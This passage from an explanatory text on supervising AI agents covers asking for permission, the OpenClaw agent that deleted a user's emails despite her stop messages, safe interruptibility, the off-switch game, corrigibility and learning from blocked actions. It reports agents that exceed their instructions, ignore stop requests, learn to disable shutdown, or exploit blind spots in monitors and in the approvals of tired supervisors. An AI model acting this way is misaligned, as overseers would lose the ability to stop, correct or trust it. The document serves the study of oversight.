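A machine can ask a good question too late for the answer to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents missing information at set points during a task, whether or not the agents asked for it. In one set of tasks, agents succeeded on 40 percent (again with three attempts) if they never learned a missing detail of the goal, 78 percent if they learned it after a tenth of the work, and 44 percent if they learned it after half. Gulati and colleagues report that information about which data to use lost its value more slowly and remained useful until about halfway through the task. In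 the same set of tasks, however, most of that benefit was gone by 30 percent of the way through. Agents given the information at that point succeeded on 36 percent of tasks, against 33 percent for agents that never received it.

When agents could choose whether and when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent, on average nearly halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models are now old, but the effect of timing probably depends more on the task than on the model, because work built on a wrong goal is wasted whichever model does it.

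An agent may also know everything it needs and still lack permission. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) showed ten models short scenarios with a proposed action, then gave them some of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked less often when carrying out the task than when judging the proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw the proposed action. Still, a company should not rely on a model's answers about when it would ask.

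The models were less likely to act when an action could not be undone, but whether other people would see the result had little effect. An agent that asks before permanently deleting a file may therefore publish one without asking.

People also disagree about when the machine should call for a human. The three students who labelled the 156 scenarios all agreed on only 79. But when the correct decision followed from a written rule, the three models that Pochampally tested were right at least 97 percent of the time. A supervisor who wants to approve every message to customers should therefore make that a written rule, and preferably have software outside the agent enforce it.

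### What a good request contains

A request for help should make clear what the supervisor has to decide. Pochampally always answered agents' questions with "Yes, go ahead with that action." Agents that had only asked for permission then acted 97.5 percent of the time. Those that had asked about timing acted only a third of the time, because "yes" does not answer a question such as whether to send an email now or on Friday.

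Suppose an agent needs to free space on a server. The message "Storage problem found. Proceed?" gives the supervisor almost nothing to judge. A better request would be: "Delete the 14 backups made before 1 March? They include the only copy of the 2024 accounts, and deletion is permanent. The alternatives are to move the backups to the archive for $9 a month or to leave them. If nobody answers by 17:00, the backups will stay, and the server will be full at about 21:00."

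This request names one decision and lists the options, much as KnowNo lists the options that remain. The supervisor can choose the archive without thinking of it herself. She can see from the warning about the accounts what she cannot undo, so she knows this request deserves more attention than most. The agent may be wrong about what the backups contain, so a link to the list of files would let her check.

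The supervisor also needs to know what happens if nobody answers, especially when too many systems call at once for her to answer them all in time. The default should usually be the option that keeps the others open, such as leaving backups in place. If waiting is harmful, as with a stolen bank card, the system should freeze the card and let the supervisor unfreeze it later. A person should choose these defaults before the agent starts work, because an agent that sets its own could treat silence as consent.

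Finally, the request should state how long an approval lasts. Otherwise, a supervisor who means to approve only the deletion of 14 backups may unknowingly approve later deletions too. Michael and Roesner found that once users had allowed Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to delete files in a folder, they could not withdraw the permission within the app. New sessions started without it, but old ones kept it if the user returned to them.

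## What happens when the system learns from being stopped or corrected?

Even a supervisor who answers an agent's requests sensibly may have to stop it in the middle of its work. The stop has to take effect, but if the agent learns from experience, the stop also becomes part of that experience and may change its later behaviour in ways she did not intend.

### An email agent that kept deleting

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked the open-source AI agent OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it began deleting emails. Willison (2026) reproduces her post and transcribes a screenshot of the messages she sent from her phone to try to stop the agent. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW"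 at 6:03. The deletions continued, and Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her as writing that she couldn't stop it "until I killed all the processes on the host".

Yue had used the same instruction for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software summarises the older parts of a long conversation to make room for more. She said the summary lost her instruction. The agent, however, told her that it remembered the rule and had violated it. She had repeated the rule in her question, so this answer is poor evidence of what was in the conversation while the agent was deleting emails.

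PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* (2026) raises the possibility that the story isn't real, partly because Yue never tried the single word "stop", which another user said would have worked. The evidence is her own posts and screenshots, but OpenClaw's code makes the story plausible. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the software previously recognised six words as commands to stop: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The word had to be the whole message, so none of Yue's messages qualified. OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" in a test version numbered for the day after her post.

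Yue's chat window therefore carried both stop commands and requests. When a message matches the list, an ordinary program ends the run, whatever the model would have done. Any other message is a request that reaches the model as more text, and the deletions stop only if the model responds by stopping. Yue could not see this difference on her phone. A separate stop button would have made it obvious, and she would not have had to choose the right words while frightened.

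A longer list of phrases helps, but it has gaps too. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* tells users to ask the agent to end a command it left running in the background, so stopping the command again depends on a request. The current list also omits "wait", so a user who learned the old list may type a word that no longer works.

An organisation can test its stop controls by giving an agent a long, harmless job, trying every available way to stop it, and counting the actions that still happen afterwards, including those by background commands and helper agents. It should also have a control that works even if the model ignores every message, such as cutting off the agent's access to an email account.

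Yue's agent also wrote a "hard rule" into its memory file to show a plan and get approval before any bulk operation. This is probably what she would have wanted it to learn, but the rule is only text, and the model may not follow it. When a system learns by changing its weights, there is no written record of what it learned, and it may have learned the wrong lesson.

### The robot that learned to stay indoors

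*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying matters more, so the robot earns a reward of 1 for carrying and 0.6 for sorting. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and takes it back inside, so it earns nothing.

If we ignore the time the robot spends walking, a trip outside is worth 1 without interruptions and 0.5 with them. A robot that learns from its rewards will therefore come to prefer sorting. The rewards correctly reflected what the owner wanted, and the person was right to rescue the robot from the rain, but the combination led the robot to avoid its more important job. In other settings, a robot might learn to disable the button that interrupts it, or to seek interruptions if they lead to more reward.

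Developers could make the same mistake with AI agents. Anthropic found that people sometimes interrupt Claude Code only because they already have enough help to continue alone. A developer who treated every interruption as a sign of bad work would penalise the agent in those cases for helping quickly.

Orseau and Armstrong wanted a robot that people can interrupt repeatedly without distorting what it learns. They first treated an interruption as a change to the robot's choices instead of an event in its world. When someone presses the button, the robot temporarily follows a different policy (a rule for choosing actions), such as going back inside. The robot then records that it went back inside, not that it tried to carry a box and failed.

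They call a learning agent safely interruptible if it comes to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. More exactly, let h be everything that has happened to the agent so far, including the interruptions. Let V\*(h) be the future reward that the best possible policy would collect from that point if nobody interrupted it, and V(h) the reward that the agent's own policy would collect. The agent is safely interruptible if

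V\*(h) − V(h) → 0

as time goes on, whatever triggers the interruptions and whatever they make it do. The warehouse robot meets this definition if it eventually goes outside whenever the choice is its own.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Whether a robot has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate how much reward will follow if the robot takes action a in situation s. After each step, the robot moves the old estimate part of the way towards a new target. If r is the reward it just received, s′ the new situation and γ a discount on future rewards, the targets are

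Q-learning: r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), taken over all possible next actions a′

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action the robot actually takes.

Suppose the robot has just gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and going back in is worth 0. Q-learning and Sarsa both update the value of going outside from the value of a next action. Q-learning uses the best next action, which is carrying, even when a person forces the robot to go back in. With no discount, it values going outside at 1, which is more than the 0.6 for sorting indoors. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next, which is carrying half the time and going back in the other half. Its estimate settles at about 0.5, so the robot stays indoors.

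Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that standard Sarsa is not. They also repair Sarsa with a small change to its update, replacing the forced action with one drawn from the policy the robot would have followed if nobody had interrupted it.

The theorem applies only when there is a finite number of situations and the robot can get from any of them to any other. Rewards must stay within fixed limits, and the robot must learn in smaller and smaller steps that do not shrink too fast. It must also keep trying every action in every situation forever, while choosing the one that looks best more and more often. An agent that can permanently delete a database doesn't meet these conditions, because it can't return to a situation in which the database existed. The theorem therefore doesn't cover many of the cases where a stop matters most.

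In the proof for Q-learning, the button also sometimes fails. If people always stopped the robot in a certain situation, it could never learn the results of its other actions there. The robot therefore ignores some presses, with a probability that falls towards zero. One schedule that satisfies the theorem sets this probability at c/√n, where n is the number of times the robot has been in the situation and c is a constant no greater than 1. With c = 1, the robot has a one in ten chance of ignoring a press on its hundredth visit and a one in a hundred chance on its ten-thousandth. A smaller c makes the button more reliable from the start but slows the robot's exploration. If the robot is at the edge of a cliff, ignoring a single press may be enough to make it fall.

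Orseau and Armstrong extended the result to an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. This agent is uncomputable, so nobody could build it, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent learner must resist interruption.

They left open whether the property extends easily to policy search, in which a system adjusts its policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers use policy search for much of the reinforcement learning they do on language models. Scheduled interruptions are another open problem. If someone shuts a robot down at 2 am every night, the robot should put down any heavy box it is carrying by 1:59, but it has no reason to do so if it acts as though it will never be interrupted.

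### The off-switch game

A safely interruptible robot learns nothing from the fact that someone stopped it. This is appropriate if the supervisor stopped it because of rain, but it wastes information if the robot was about to do harm. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that treats a press of the switch as evidence about what people want.

The robot aims to do what is valuable for a particular human, but it is uncertain how valuable its planned action would be. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it continue or switches it off. Switching off has a value of 0.

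Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot defers to a human who never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot does best by leaving its off switch working, even though it estimates that the action is probably good.

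If she instead makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. The next table compares this robot with two that are certain.

| What the robot believes about the action | Act | Switch itself off | Defer, human never wrong | Defer, human wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 with probability 0.6, −10 with probability 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
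| Certainly +10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Certainly −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

A robot that is certain of an action's value gains nothing by deferring. It learns nothing from the human's decision, so at best she does what it would have done anyway, and any mistake she makes is a loss. Deferring is also pointless if her decision doesn't depend on the action's value. If she lets the robot continue with probability p whatever it is about to do, deferring is worth 2p, which is never more than the 2 it would get by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare being switched off in this way to being struck by lightning.

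The robot therefore needs to be uncertain, and the human has to be reasonably good at judging its plans. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

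Real supervisors may also give the system less reason to defer. If a supervisor approves every good action but stops bad ones only as often as Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands, deferring to her is worth about 2.5, barely more than acting. Habituation can also make people careless about high-stakes requests, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human errs less often when more is at stake.

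A more serious weakness is that the robot bases its decision on its own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose the action has a 40 percent chance of being bad, but the robot is certain that it is good. If the human errs 20 percent of the time, the robot expects 10 from acting and 8 from deferring, so it acts. At the true odds, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 4. The game gives a mistaken robot a reason to accept correction only if the robot suspects that it may be mistaken.

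### Corrigibility

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down, or at least doesn't resist. The usual argument for expecting resistance is that nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running, or as Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". People make this argument in reply to those who have claimed that a machine will not resist unless someone programs it to preserve itself.

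In 2015, Soares and colleagues studied whether designers could remove this reason to resist shutdown by changing the agent's utility function, the score it tries to maximise, without otherwise changing its behaviour. Suppose an agent scores 100 if it finishes its task and 20 if someone shuts it down first. It loses 80 points by being shut down, so it has an incentive to disable the shutdown button. The designers could add points for being shut down to compensate. If they add less than 80, the agent still does better by disabling the button. If they add more, it does better by getting somebody to press it. If they add exactly 80, it scores the same whether or not it is shut down. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this indifference was the best that Soares and colleagues could achieve.

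Indifference to being stopped is better than resistance, but it is fragile. If the stop button breaks and the agent would lose one point by repairing it, an indifferent agent has no reason to do so. It also has no reason to add a button to a helper it has built without one.

The off-switch game is partly a reply to this, because an uncertain robot has a positive reason to keep its switch working. However, the researcher Ryan Carey later gave examples in which a programmer's mistake about the robot's possible goals removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Orseau and Armstrong's paper offers a different reply, in which the agent learns as if interruptions did not exist. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2016) called it a new angle of attack on corrigibility. A safely interruptible agent has no incentive to resist the button, but it also has no incentive to keep the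 button working.

These arguments concern idealised agents that maximise a score, and language models may behave differently. Researchers have begun to test whether current models accept shutdown, and the results vary with the model and the wording of its instructions.

### Learning from blocked actions

A supervisor who blocks an action because it is dangerous usually wants the system to learn from the block. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether human blocking could let a system learn a task without causing a catastrophe. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't do this, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make a mistake, or a similar one, before it can learn to avoid it.

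The researchers used three Atari video games and defined a catastrophe in each: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. For 4.5 hours, one researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game. If the system chose a catastrophic action, the researcher substituted a safe one and the system received a penalty. The researchers then trained a second network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it replaced the human for the next 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

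Without supervision, the systems caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell 50-fold, from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000, but this was well short of the goal of no catastrophes.

The Blocker failed in Road Runner because dangerous situations in that game are more varied, and the learning system found some that the Blocker did not recognise. The system keeps trying actions, and the Blocker stops and penalises only the ones it recognises as dangerous. If an action the Blocker misses brings reward, the system learns to repeat it, even without any intention of evading its supervisor. A Blocker that is accurate when it takes over can therefore become less accurate as the system learns, and Saunders and colleagues suggest that people return from time to time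 to label new examples.

When Saunders and colleagues penalised catastrophic actions without blocking them, the systems caused far fewer catastrophes than with no supervision, but never stopped causing them. In Pong, the system kept forgetting how bad the forbidden zone was and had to enter it again to relearn. Even after correcting a system many times, a supervisor may therefore be unable to remove the block safely.

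These games took a modest amount of human time, but Saunders and colleagues estimated that other Atari games would take years. The safer the system already is, the longer a person has to watch to see each dangerous action. As a rough calculation, suppose the Blocker needs 10,000 examples of dangerous actions, and the person can check four actions a second. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, she has to watch 10 million actions, which takes about 694 hours, or 17 working weeks. If one in 100,000 is dangerous, it takes about 33 working years.

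The games were also unusually easy to supervise. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment, without any skill at the game. In many real tasks, the decisive mistake comes long before the harm, so a supervisor would have to understand the task well enough to see where the mistake will lead.

Later work tried to reduce the labour. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) describes a system that first learns a model of how its environment responds, then uses that model to plan. A person supervises this planner, and the resulting examples train the Blocker with less data. A second system then learns the task under the Blocker's supervision.

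The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is newer than the Blocker but similar to it, and it also misses some dangerous actions. If a developer trained an agent with such a classifier as the only safeguard, the agent could learn to take the dangerous actions the classifier misses, as the system in Road Runner did.

### Careless approvals as training data

Saunders and colleagues could rely on their examples because one person did nothing but watch the game for 4.5 hours. Users' approvals of AI agents' requests in ordinary work are much less reliable, because users have their own jobs to do and get used to the requests.

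Mitchell and colleagues warn that these approvals can make later supervision worse. Developers often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users object. A tired supervisor might approve a doubtful plan that an alert one would question, because the explanation is fluent. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. These make the next supervisor less likely to look closely, and her approvals also become training data.

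Some invented completion rates show how this could make an agent more dangerous. Suppose it can do a task by a safe method that works 80 percent of the time or a dangerous shortcut that works 95 percent of the time. It earns a reward when the user approves the method and the task succeeds. Users approve 97 percent of requests for the safe method, the overall approval rate in Claude Code, and 86.4 percent of requests for the shortcut, the testers' rate for dangerous commands. The average rewards are

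safe method: 0.97 × 0.80 ≈ 0.78

shortcut: 0.864 × 0.95 ≈ 0.82.

Training would therefore favour the shortcut, even though users refuse it more often than the safe method. It would favour the safe method only if users refused the shortcut more than about 18 percent of the time. If they refused it 90 percent of the time, the shortcut's average reward would be only about 0.1.

Mitchell and colleagues add that a model that can predict what a supervisor is unlikely to inspect may learn to fail in those places. They give an argument for this feedback loop but no measurements. Its strength depends on how much weight a developer gives to approvals in training, and a developer who also rewards the model for passing independent safety checks may avoid it.

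Mitchell and colleagues accept that approvals can be used in training, but only if developers audit them against independent measures of how well people are supervising. They suggest checking whether the agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as users show signs of fatigue, and comparing the agent's summaries with the raw log of its actions. Developers could also plant errors in some requests. If a user approves one, the developer could leave that session's other approvals out of the training data, since the user may not have read those requests either.
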